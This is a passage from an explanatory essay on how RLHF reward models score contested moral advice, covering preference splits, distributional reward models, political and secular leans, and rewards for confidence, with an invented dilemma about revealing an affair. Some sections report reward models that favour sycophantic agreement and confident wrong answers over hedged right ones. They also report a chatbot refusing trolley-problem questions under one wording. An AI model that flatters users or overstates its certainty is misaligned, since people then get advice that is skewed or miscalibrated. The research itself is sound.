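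| Reward model | Test data | Agreed pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, merged labels | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Skywork, 27B | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Bradley-Terry, merged labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Nemotron, 70B (gap) | MultiPref | 7.33 | 3.48 |
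| Regression, merged labels (gap) | HelpSteer2 | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Regression, every vote (gap) | HelpSteer2 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' preferences were about as strong on diverging pairs as on agreed pairs. The effect was mildest in the regression model trained on merged labels, whose average gap on diverging pairs was 1.22, between its figures for tied and agreed pairs. That gap rose to 1.34 on pairs with significant preferences on both sides, although these pairs divided people most. LLM judges also named a winner about as often on diverging pairs as on agreed ones.

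On tied pairs, where most annotators saw no difference between the answers, Skywork's average of 0.76 amounts to predicting that people favour one answer by about three to one.

A strong preference on a diverging pair can be correct. If three of four annotators prefer an answer, the best-fitting probability is 0.75, which is close to what several of these models predict for agreed pairs. Four votes are also a small sample, so some agreed pairs are probably contested too. More seriously, the models barely distinguish the two groups. A developer who saw a large margin between "tell her" and "do not tell her" could not infer from it that people agree.

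### Why training on every vote did not cure the problem

Training on every vote weakened the models' preferences on all types of pairs. On MultiPref, the predicted probability fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on tied pairs. The models' preferences on diverging pairs were still similar to those on agreed pairs.

The formula for the best margin assumes that the model can set each pair's margin freely. A standard reward model can't, because it scores each answer without seeing the alternative. Its margin between "tell her" and a refusal must therefore equal its margin between "tell her" and "do not tell her" plus its margin between "do not tell her" and the refusal. The margins that best fit real votes need not add up this way.

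In an invented case, people split evenly between "tell her" and "do not tell her", 90 per cent prefer "tell her" to a refusal, and 60 per cent prefer "do not tell her" to a refusal. These votes could come from people who each have a sensible ranking, for example if many supporters of "tell her" thought it better to refuse than to advise silence, while most supporters of silence thought any advice better than a refusal. The best margins for the three pairs are 0, 2.20 and 0.41, but no set of three scores can produce them. The table shows the closest Bradley-Terry fit if all three pairs have the same number of votes.

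| Comparison | Share of voters preferring the first answer | Share predicted by the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell her" against "do not tell her" | 50% | 61% |
| "Tell her" against refusal | 90% | 79% |
| "Do not tell her" against refusal | 60% | 71% |

The model gives "tell her" a margin of 0.44 over the opposite verdict, even though it was trained on every vote and the public is evenly divided. The margin comes entirely from how the two verdicts compare with the refusal.

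The model also has to predict from the text how annotators will split on a new pair. This is hard when people disagree about a feature that they like on average. Zhang and colleagues note that preference data as a whole tends to favour longer answers, while individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. A reward model that learned the average taste for length would give a long answer a large margin over a short one, even though such pairs tend to split annotators. Something similar could happen with a moral value. If most people in the training data put honesty first, an answer that appealed strongly to honesty would score well even in a dilemma where a large minority objected to it.

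Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't distinguish between them. One test would be to train a model that takes both answers as input together and check whether its margins follow the votes more closely.

### Equally good answers with unequal scores

The large gaps on tied pairs suggest that reward models are poor at scoring two answers equally. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on questions with several correct answers. For the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", one Skywork model scored Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, scored higher than Farah, at −18.8. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 18-point gap between the two correct answers would mean that people prefer Djokovic by about 66 million to one.

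The team separates two abilities that ordinary accuracy scores do not distinguish. Discriminative ability is the chance that a better answer scores higher than a worse one by more than a small tolerance. Specificity is the chance that two equally good answers score within that tolerance of each other. A reward model can do well on the first and poorly on the second. Suppose answers come in distinct levels of quality and the reward model adds random error of up to half the distance between levels. A better answer would still always score higher, so the model would get a perfect result on a benchmark that only compares better answers with worse ones. But with a tolerance of a tenth of the distance between levels, only 19 per cent of equally good pairs would score within the tolerance.

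Real reward models showed this pattern on the part of RewardBench 2 where each prompt has several correct answers. The team set the tolerance at 10 per cent of the spread of scores for each prompt. They also tested a remedy called clustering, which substitutes a single rank for scores that are probably equivalent.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clustered |
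|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

These specificity figures may be somewhat harsh, because the team also counted all incorrect answers to a prompt as equally bad, even though some are closer to the truth than others.

Clustering does not require retraining the reward model. The model scores each answer four times, each time with a random 2 per cent of its internal units switched off, and the variation between runs is used to estimate its uncertainty. An algorithm then groups answers whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen threshold. For both Skywork models that threshold was 10 points, which would mean odds of about 22,000 to one under the Bradley-Terry formula. Viswanathan and colleagues trained policies on raw and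 clustered scores and tested them on mathematics and instruction-following. The policies trained on clustered scores never did significantly worse and often did better, but training took about 15 per cent longer.

Clustering could stop a policy from learning an accidental preference between two equally good wordings of "tell her", but it is less suited to opposite verdicts. Variation between runs, like variation between reward models, measures uncertainty about the score, which can be low even when people are deeply divided. For example, a reward model could give "tell her" the same large lead in all four runs. If clustering did group the two verdicts together, it would erase a real 65/35 majority along with the noise.

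Viswanathan and colleagues assume that every answer has a true quality, and they treat preferences that come from personal context or subjective interpretation as artefacts. This is reasonable for questions about Wimbledon winners, but odd for the sister's dilemma, where a person's view of honesty and loyalty is the reason for the preference.

Jiang and colleagues studied equally good answers in open-ended chat. They collected votes on response pairs and 25 ratings, from 1 to 5, for each of 750 single answers. They then compared the average ratings with the scores of six reward models ranked near the top of RewardBench. The correlation fell when they kept only answers of similar quality, or only the 2 to 16 per cent of answers with the most varied ratings. It also fell for score margins on response pairs. The team concludes that reward models fail to give similar scores to equally good answers,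 and so push policies towards one of them.

A fall in correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because any imperfect measure ranks answers less accurately when they are close in quality. Suppose a reward model's scores equal the true quality plus random error with the same spread. The correlation between scores and quality is then 0.71. If a researcher keeps only answers whose quality varies half as much, the correlation drops to 0.45, although the model is no worse. Correlation also ignores scale, so it would be the same if every margin were ten times larger. The results show that reward model scores are a poor guide to small differences in average opinion, but not how large the margins on divided pairs were.

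### Why accuracy stalls near 70 per cent

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, tested reward models on everyday and creative requests. They took 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where people ask two chatbots the same question and vote for the better answer, and left out requests that called for technical accuracy. Two annotators reviewed 50 of the comparisons and found both answers acceptable in over 92 per cent of them.

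The team tested seven reward models on held-out votes from the same collection as DailyBench, their benchmark of 522 everyday prompts for ranking chatbots. The models' accuracy ranged from 59.0 to 84.1 per cent on RewardBench 2, where most questions have a clearly better answer, but only from 60.0 to 68.7 per cent on the held-out votes. Two models that were 12.8 points apart on RewardBench 2 were only 0.2 points apart on these votes.

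Jia and colleagues suggest that people split roughly 70/30 on such requests. If 70 per cent of people prefer answer A and each label records one random person's choice, a model that always picks A is right 70 per cent of the time, and any other strategy does worse. More training data cannot raise this limit, because the remaining 30 per cent of labels come from people who prefer B.

The ceiling equals the average size of the larger camp, so a 70 per cent ceiling could mean that opinion splits 70/30 on every pair, or that half the pairs split 90/10 and the other half 50/50. The true ceiling could also be higher, with the reward models falling short of it because of their own errors. Telling these possibilities apart would take several votes on each pair, but each LMArena comparison has only one.

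Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the margins. On a 70/30 pair, a model with a margin of 0.85 and a model with a margin of 8.5 both score 70 per cent if they favour the majority's answer. But the average penalty is 0.61 for the first model and 2.55 for the second. Anyone testing reward models on moral dilemmas should therefore report both accuracy and the penalty on individual votes, with the penalty calculated after rescaling each model's scores.

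A model can beat the ceiling if it is given information about the person who voted. Jia and colleagues trained reward models that read the prompt, both answers and a stated criterion, such as a preference for concise answers. On topics held out from training, their 4-billion-parameter version reached an average accuracy of 95.6 per cent, against 84.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 with the same criteria. The same base model reached only 64.6 per cent when they trained it on the votes without criteria. This comparison overstates how much the criteria help, because a language model wrote them after reading both answers and working out why someone might prefer each one, and a criterion that describes the winning answer makes it easier to identify.

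Still, the method suits moral dilemmas. "Put honesty first" would favour telling the sister, and "avoid causing pain" would favour silence, so either criterion might give a contested pair a fairly clear answer. People asking for advice rarely state such a criterion, so the chatbot would have to ask or guess.

### What a single score cannot express

Suppose that five people rate two answers about the sister from 1 to 5. A forceful "tell her" receives 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1, and a cautious answer receives 3 from everyone. An ideal regression model trained to minimize squared error would predict the average rating, so it would score both answers 3. In a Bradley-Terry model, the best margin between them would be zero, because two people prefer the forceful answer, two prefer the cautious one and one is indifferent. Neither model's scores would show that people disagreed about the forceful answer but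 agreed on a middling rating for the cautious one.

According to *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book, the usual justification for a single score is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions. One condition is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The lecture argues that the preferences used in RLHF meet essentially none of the conditions, because they drift over time, depend on context and framing, and combine several dimensions in one number.

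Pooling annotators' votes can also produce cyclic preferences, even if each annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators rank the options "tell her", "tell her husband to confess" and "keep quiet". The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers confession, then silence, then telling, and the third prefers silence, then telling, then confession. By two votes to one, telling beats confession, confession beats silence, and silence beats telling. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three options the same score.

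### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts how scores vary across people. The mean-variance model that Zhang and colleagues propose works as follows.

1. For each answer, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a bell curve of scores across annotators.
2. For a response pair, it subtracts one curve from the other. The difference has a mean of μ_A − μ_B and, if the two scores are independent, a variance of σ_A² + σ_B².
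3. Fixed cut-offs turn the difference into votes. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and 1.5 or more as a significant one. The negative side works the same way for B.
4. Training adjusts the model until the predicted shares of each kind of vote are as close as possible to the actual shares, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

During training, the team also accounts for each annotator's tendency to score similar answers similarly. They reduce the variance of the score difference when many annotators called the pair a tie.

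The following calculation shows what the standard deviation adds. The two rows differ only in that number. Both have means of 3.2 for A and 3.0 for B, so a single-score model would give both the same margin of 0.2.

| σ of each answer | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 14% | 85% | 1% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 22% | 21% | 23% | 18% | 16% |

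With the small standard deviation, nearly everyone sees a tie, as they might between two wordings of "tell her". With the large one, 43 per cent prefer A, 34 per cent prefer B and many feel strongly, as they might about opposite verdicts. To rank pairs by how contested they are, the team subtracts a multiple of the two standard deviations from the gap between the means. A lower result should mean that people are more divided.

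They also trained a classification model on HelpSteer2 to predict the probability of each rating from 1 to 5. The model flags an answer as divisive when it predicts that annotators will give it both the lowest and the highest rating. Unlike a bell curve, the predicted distribution can have two peaks, so it could match the ratings 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1 exactly.

The team measured success with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair, meaning one with significant preferences on both sides, as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For single-score models, the team treated a smaller margin as a sign of disagreement. Accuracy in the table is the share of individual annotators' preferences that the model predicted correctly.

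| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, merged labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean-variance | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Classification | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The single-score models did slightly worse than guessing, so their margins were, if anything, a little larger on diverging pairs than on agreed ones. On each dataset, the best distributional model improved AUROC by about 0.16 with little or no loss of accuracy. An earlier method for training mean-variance models, which ignores ties and preference strength, reached an AUROC of only 0.549 on MultiPref and predicted preferences much less accurately.

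An AUROC of 0.648 is modest, since the model puts the pair in the wrong order about a third of the time. Its performance on moral dilemmas is unknown. It might do better because a dilemma may be easy to recognise from the prompt alone, or worse because a model that learned about disagreement from arguments over length and formatting might not classify two twelve-word verdicts on the sister as divisive. The obvious remedy would be to train on many moral pairs with several votes each, which would also allow a proper test.

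### Choosing an answer once the split is known

Even a perfect forecast of opinion would not determine what the chatbot should tell the sibling, because the developer would still have to choose a rule for comparing the ratings, and that choice is a moral one. Given the two sets of ratings above, a developer who wants the highest average has no reason to prefer either answer. One who wants the most ratings of 4 or 5 would choose the forceful "tell her", which pleases two people out of five. One who wants to avoid ratings of 1 or 2 would choose the cautious answer.

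Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive pairs from training or handling them separately, so that the policy does not learn to serve a single viewpoint. Removing them is simpler but not neutral, because equal scores leave the starting policy's odds unchanged. If that policy already leaned towards "do not tell her", it would continue to do so.

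## Which moral positions score higher

Only a pattern across many questions would show that a reward model favours a moral position, such as putting honesty first. Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured accuracy on ETHICS and Moral Stories, but high accuracy on them is not evidence that a model favours such a position.

People who call reward models biased often combine three claims that need separate evidence: that the models favor particular positions, that this preference comes from the annotators, and that it is wrong. For instance, a reward model could have picked up a preference for honesty from its base model rather than its annotators, and honesty could still be the better answer.

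### Reading an opinion from scores

Opinion surveys supply many questions together with the answers that different social groups gave. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used such data to test seven open reward models. Each model scored every answer option to a question, and a softmax function turned the scores into shares:

share of an option = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all options

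With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Elle then measured how far the model's shares lay from the shares of a social group that chose each option:

alignment = 1 − distance / largest possible distance, averaged over all questions

Suppose 70 per cent of survey respondents say yes when asked whether a person should tell a sister about her husband's old affair. A reward model scores "yes" at 1.0 and "no" at 0.6, which the softmax turns into 60 and 40 per cent. For options with a natural order, Elle used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to match the other. Here 10 per cent has to move one step, so the distance is 0.10 and the alignment is 0.90. If 55 per cent of people over 65 say yes and 80 per cent of people under 30 do, the model's alignment is 0.95 with the older group and 0.80 with the younger one.

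Elle applied the method to two collections. OpinionQA has 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. PRISM contains conversations in which people from many parts of the world gave feedback on chatbots' replies. Overall alignment on PRISM ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver model to 0.930 for the larger of two Pythia models, and alignment varied more between reward models than between social groups.

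The models were more similar in which groups they matched best. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 would mean all seven ranked the groups in the same order. The models best matched people from the American South who had less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while people with strong political ideologies and members of some religious groups ranked low. On PRISM, the rankings were less similar, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.66 depending on the attribute, such as age or religion.

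Elle also tried to shift the lean with prompts that described a person ("I was born as a female"), told the model to answer as a member of a group, or included a survey question and answer about the person's background. The effects were small across 180 groups, and most models matched a group better without the prompt.

All seven models date from about 2023, so these results may not describe current ones.

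### Is the softmax a fair reading?

When a Bradley-Terry reward model scores two answers, the softmax of the scores predicts the share of annotators who would prefer each text. Those shares may differ from how the same annotators would answer an opinion poll.

Differences in scale are a bigger problem, because the softmax gives a one-point gap the same weight in every model, regardless of the model's usual range of scores. The table continues the invented example and changes only the scores.

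| Scores for "yes" and "no" | Model's shares | Alignment with everyone (70/30) | With over-65s (55/45) | With under-30s (80/20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.6 | 60/40 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 10 and 6 | 98/2 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Equal | 50/50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Multiplying both scores by ten doesn't change which answer scores higher, but it lowers the model's overall alignment and switches its best match from the older group to the younger one. A model that scores both answers equally still appears most aligned with the over-65s, because they are the most evenly divided.

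This could account for part of Elle's findings. If several of the seven models gave similar scores to all the options, their shares would be nearly even, so they would all match groups with widely spread answers and fail to match people with strong ideologies. For PRISM, whose options have no natural order, Elle used the Jensen-Shannon distance. A model that scored two options equally would then have an alignment of 0.83 with a public split 70/30, which is about the middle of Elle's reported range. Adding a model that scores every option equally to the test would show how much of the agreement reflects shared opinions. A researcher could also fit a multiplier for each model's scores, using pairs with known votes, before applying the softmax.

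Two reward models that rank the answers the same way can produce different policies, because in the formula for the ideal policy, the odds of giving one answer over another depend on the margin between their scores. Elle's argument that training depends only on the ranking holds for a procedure that picks the top-scoring answer.

The format of the question also needs checking. Elle tried alternatives to its usual format on only one survey question, where the ranking of the options held up. Work on chatbots suggests that one question is too few. An earlier study had found that GPT-4o gave fewer utilitarian answers than a reasoning model to the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley would kill one person but save several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) traced the difference to the wording "Should I...?", which had led GPT-4o to refuse. When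 asked "Is it morally permissible...?", all four OpenAI models in the new test gave mostly utilitarian answers. A reward model always gives a score, but it might score a refusal highly under one wording and poorly under another.

### Secular and left-leaning answers

The evidence closest to moral advice comes from tests of full replies. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) matched statements from the World Values Survey, an international survey of moral and cultural beliefs, with questions that real users had asked chatbots, such as "Do you consider family important?" For each question, GPT-4o wrote two replies that implied opposite views of the statement, then rewrote them in 16 styles. The team tested two trained reward models from the Skywork series and four LLM judges.

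When given no information about the user, all six reward models tended to score replies higher if they gave God little importance, played down national pride and respect for authority, and put self-expression and quality of life ahead of economic and physical security. Their scores differed most on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. Each stance appeared in every style, so length or tone is unlikely to explain the shared pattern.

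The test has only 24 questions, and a single language model wrote all the replies. The two replies to a question were also not always opposites. On abortion, one sometimes took a side while the other was just more neutral, so a reward model that scored neutral answers higher could appear to favor one side.

Research on party politics has found a lean in the same general direction. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, of similar length and style. All three open reward models they tested gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores. The lean grew with model size, but the models also had different training data, so size may not be the cause.

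The lean varied widely by topic. The team used a regression to estimate a general lean and an adjustment for each topic. Added together, these put the left-leaning statement ahead by about 1.4 points on climate change and animal rights, 0.5 on the death penalty and 0.3 on immigration. The right-leaning statement led by about 0.1 on taxation. These figures pool models with different scales, so the pattern across topics is more informative than the size of each lead.

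Nobody appears to have repeated this left-right test on the reward models of 2025 or 2026. There are more studies of chatbots. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews those studies and reports that most leading models lean mildly or strongly left on polarised topics. A chatbot's lean could come from any stage of its training, so these studies are only indirect evidence about reward models.

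A reward model's lean on religion or climate policy doesn't clearly predict how it will weigh honesty against kindness in the sister's dilemma, because secular people and left-wing voters disagree among themselves about whether to reveal an old affair.

### Which features of an answer raise its score

A reward model might score "tell her" higher because of its moral stance, or because that answer happened to be more fluent or cheerful. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, separate such influences with a regression. They label each answer for the presence or absence of 19 features and fit

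score = prompt effect + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + ... + error

Each β estimates how many points a feature adds when the other features stay the same. Two answers to the same prompt share the prompt effect, so it cancels out of their score margin, leaving only the features on which they differ.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for putting honesty first and 0.8 for a cheerful tone. A sober "tell her" would then lose by 0.3 to a cheerful "do not tell her", even though the model rewards honesty. Regression can separate the two effects, but only if the features vary independently. If every honest answer in the data were also sober, it could not. Revel's team dropped features that could largely be predicted from the others.

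They applied the method to HH-RLHF, a dataset of 160,800 response pairs about helpful and harmless behaviour, and to two versions of a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, only one of which had been trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the feature labels. The version without HH-RLHF training scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, other things being equal. The version with it scored harmless texts 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. Respect for privacy, helpfulness, eloquence and positive sentiment also raised the score, although the bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

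The dataset's developers set out to teach harmlessness and helpfulness, and either verdict on the sister could be both harmless and helpful. Applying the regression to moral dilemmas would require labels such as "puts honesty first" or "appeals to loyalty". The method allows this, but the labels need care because Revel and colleagues found that some of theirs changed when a different language model did the labelling.

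The trained reward model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26 per cent of pairs. In 8 per cent of all pairs, the version without HH-RLHF agreed with the human choice but the trained version did not. Revel's team attributes part of this disagreement to ambiguous entries. GPT-4 Turbo gave both answers the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73 per cent of pairs, and team members who read such pairs often could not tell the answers apart. Where the labels differed, they favoured the human choice in 86 per cent of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but in only 34 per cent of those that both got wrong.

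Some of those human choices were probably mistakes, but others may have reflected a value that the two labels didn't cover. Yes-or-no labels for helpfulness and harmlessness would also fail to distinguish "tell her" from "do not tell her", so the 73 per cent could include contested pairs as well as careless or trivial ones.

### How far the annotators explain the lean

There is good evidence that annotators' views can pass into a model. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), researchers collected labels for online comments on LGBTQ+ news and trained separate classifiers on the labels of Republicans, Democrats and independents. The classifiers agreed with one another more than the three groups had, but they still differed along political lines. The change in the OpenAssistant model's treatment of harmlessness is also consistent with this, since only one of the two versions was trained on HH-RLHF.

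A study of simulated driving also examines how raters' preferences affect a policy's choices. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to choose between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right when a car cannot avoid a crash. They wrote 200 scenarios and encoded each as 40 numbers describing features such as the car's speed and the pedestrians in each path. A codebook defined the utilitarian choice as the one that hit the fewest pedestrians. Two college students with no training in ethical theory then compared possible actions and said which was more ethical, and the team fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to their answers.

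The program trained with this feedback made the utilitarian choice in 42.5 per cent of test scenarios. In about half, it instead chose what the team describes as self-sacrifice, which the raters had rewarded. When the team removed the human feedback and used only a hand-designed reward, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. The team concludes that the program faithfully learned the raters' morality, including their reluctance to actively redirect harm onto someone.

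That conclusion is too strong. Swerving left was the utilitarian choice in half of the scenarios, but the program trained on human feedback never swerved left, though it did swerve right. A rater who admires self-sacrifice has no obvious reason to dislike left more than right, so part of the low accuracy probably came from a failure in training. Mbrice and colleagues say the reward model overfit to noise in the raters' preferences. They also acknowledge that two people cannot represent the public.

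One advantage of the simulation over text is that its reward model is a small network that takes numbers as input, with no pretrained language model whose values could influence the scores. The simulation therefore illustrates fairly cleanly how raters' preferences can move a policy away from a written moral rule. It can't show which positions people favor when they compare written advice, or how a verdict's wording and length affect its score. A rater who rewards a car for sacrificing its passengers might not want a chatbot to recommend a similar sacrifice to a worried sibling.

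For text models, annotators are probably not the whole explanation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls any systematic tilt in a learned reward "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution", but its analysis sets aside the limits on data and model capacity that real reward models have. Reward models also start from a base model, and Christian and colleagues trace some differences in values to it.

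Fulay and colleagues provide a counterexample. They trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, rather than to match anyone's preferences. They used four datasets of facts and base models of three sizes, and removed the little political content they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher on average. To test whether incidental differences in style could explain this, the team trained a simple model that saw only short word sequences. It reproduced the lean on only one of the four datasets, so most of the effect remains unexplained. The lean could come from the base models, or from links between factual and political language that the checks missed.

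The make-up of the annotators also does not predict every result. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites research showing that language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. If reward models simply copied such annotators, Elle's seven models should not have matched less-educated Southerners best. Either those models had unusual annotators, or other factors outweighed the annotators' influence, or the softmax distorted the ranking.

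The most direct test would be to train reward models from one base model on the votes of different groups, then compare their score margins on the same contested pairs. Repeating this with a second base model would separate the effect of the votes from the effect of the base model.

### When a lean is a fault

Whether a lean is wrong depends on what the reward model is for. If it is meant to predict the annotators' votes and 60 per cent of them put honesty first, a margin of 0.41 for "tell her" is correct, and a margin of zero would be an error. If it is meant to reflect public opinion, the same margin is a fault when the annotators don't represent the public. If it is meant to favour good moral advice, neither the annotators' votes nor public opinion can settle which margin is right, because a majority can be mistaken.

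The reward models' secular lean may meet some standards and not others. Ghate and colleagues sorted about 94,000 respondents to the World Values Survey into four groups. The largest group, at 41 per cent, held traditional values and put security first. The reward models tended to prefer the views of the secular group that favoured self-expression, which made up 29 per cent. The lean therefore does not accurately represent the survey's respondents. A developer whose users were mostly secular might find it accurate enough, and a committed secularist might think it correct however many people shared it.

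*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* argues that training for the usual goals of alignment will always produce a left-leaning model. If so, a developer who wanted political balance would have to give up part of those goals. That would not make the lean right, since an unavoidable side effect can still be bad.

### Conditioning the score on the user's values

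One response is that a reward model should score each answer by the values of the person asking, without a fixed lean of its own. EVALUESTEER tests how well existing models can do this. Its 288 invented users combine 18 sets of values, drawn from real survey respondents, with 16 sets of style preferences. A full profile contains about 200 statements about values and four about style. The model reads the profile, a question and two answers, and must choose the answer that suits the user. The answers take different stances in some pairs and differ only in style in others.

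The best model chose correctly 42 per cent of the time without a profile and about 75 per cent with the full profile. The best models exceeded 99 per cent when given only the facts relevant to the question. That last figure is inflated, because the test included only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given the relevant facts. The gap still suggests that the models' main difficulty is finding the few statements that matter among about 200.

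Stating a person's values also seems to work better than stating their demographic group, which Elle's prompts mostly did. This makes sense, since knowing that someone is a woman or lives in the South is little help in predicting whether she would tell her sister.

When a user's values favored one reply and their preferred style favored the other, and the prompt did not say which should count for more, all six models followed style more often than values, by an average of about 33 percentage points. The bias persisted when the team cut the profile to four statements of each kind, so the length of the values section does not explain it. A reward model told that the sibling values honesty and likes gentle replies might therefore score a gentle "do not tell her" above a blunt "tell her".

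EVALUESTEER's users are also simpler than real ones, because their preferences always follow from their stated values. Real people are often inconsistent, and few would give a chatbot 200 statements about themselves. Ghate and colleagues warn that collecting such profiles raises questions of privacy and consent, and that the same techniques could help someone push users towards an ideology.

Conditioning a reward model on the user's values could also make chatbots more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that if raters favour replies that affirm a user's stance, the learned reward will favour agreement. Conditioning would come close to making agreement the goal. The chatbot would tell the sibling who prefers to avoid conflict that silence is best, and it would have no profile of the sister, who has the most at stake.

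Developers could instead choose which way a reward model leans and make that choice visible. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds reward models from written criteria with adjustable weights, then uses their scores to select answers for fine-tuning. One of its tests rates answers to 2,000 questions on 25 political topics from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative). With a similar design for moral advice, outsiders could see how much weight a developer had given to honesty and to sparing people pain, and could object.

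## Confident verdicts against hedged ones

"You should tell her" and "I think you should probably tell her, but I'm not certain" give the sibling the same verdict, so any difference in their scores comes from the doubt or from the extra words that express it. On factual questions, reward models usually score the hedged version lower, sometimes by enough to rank a confident wrong answer above a hedged right one. There is less evidence on personal and moral advice, and it is more mixed.

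### Early tests

An early experiment, published in 2024, used a small DeBERTa-based reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The researchers scored only the opening words of replies to questions about the capitals of various countries. Plain openings such as "The answer is" scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86.

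Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings predicts that people prefer the plain one by about 360 to one. But annotators for the datasets behind this reward model chose hedged texts only 9 per cent less often than plain ones, which would justify a gap of 0.2 at most. The reward model seems to have greatly exaggerated their slight dislike of hedging, though the replies broke off before naming a capital, and such fragments may produce unusual scores. Emphatic openings also scored below plain ones. If that carried over to the sister's dilemma, "You should tell her" would outscore both "I'm certain you should tell her" and the hedged version.

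Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested confidence stated as a number. They took answers from RewardBench, added an instruction to report confidence from 0 to 10, and attached a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to each answer. ArmoRM and the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy both consistently favoured the high-confidence copy of an otherwise identical answer, whether it was the designated better answer or the worse one. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse answer had high confidence, the models picked the worse answer much more often than before.

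Their remedy fine-tunes the reward model on four versions of each pair, with the penalty

−ln σ(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − ln σ(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high))

The first term rewards high confidence in the better answer, and the second rewards low confidence in the worse one. On a set of school maths problems, training a Llama policy with the corrected reward model raised its accuracy by 2.73 points and lowered its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, by 6.44 points.

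On a contested pair, this remedy depends heavily on how developers record the votes. If they record only the majority label, a 60/40 split would train the reward model to favor high confidence in "tell her" and low confidence in "do not tell her". If they record every vote, the reward for confidence would reflect how divided opinion is, and the best margin between the confident and doubtful versions would be 0.41 for "tell her" and −0.41 for "do not tell her".

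### Five reward models on questions with right answers

In the fullest test so far, *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested three second-version Skywork models, one model from the research institute AllenAI, and the OpenAssistant model that scored the capitals. The questions came from four collections covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and assorted reasoning tasks. Each answer appeared in a direct form, "The answer is...", and a hedged form that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...".

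The team set out the order in which a competent reward model should score the four possible answers. With C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for added uncertainty, the order is

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

A reward model should score a right answer above a wrong one, however they are phrased. Expressing doubt should lower a right answer's score, because the doubt is misplaced, and raise a wrong answer's score, because it warns the reader.

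The reward models broke this order in two places. They usually scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged version of the same answer. They also often scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged right one, so their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the right answer was hedged. The table shows both results before and after the team's correction, and its middle columns give the range across the four collections.

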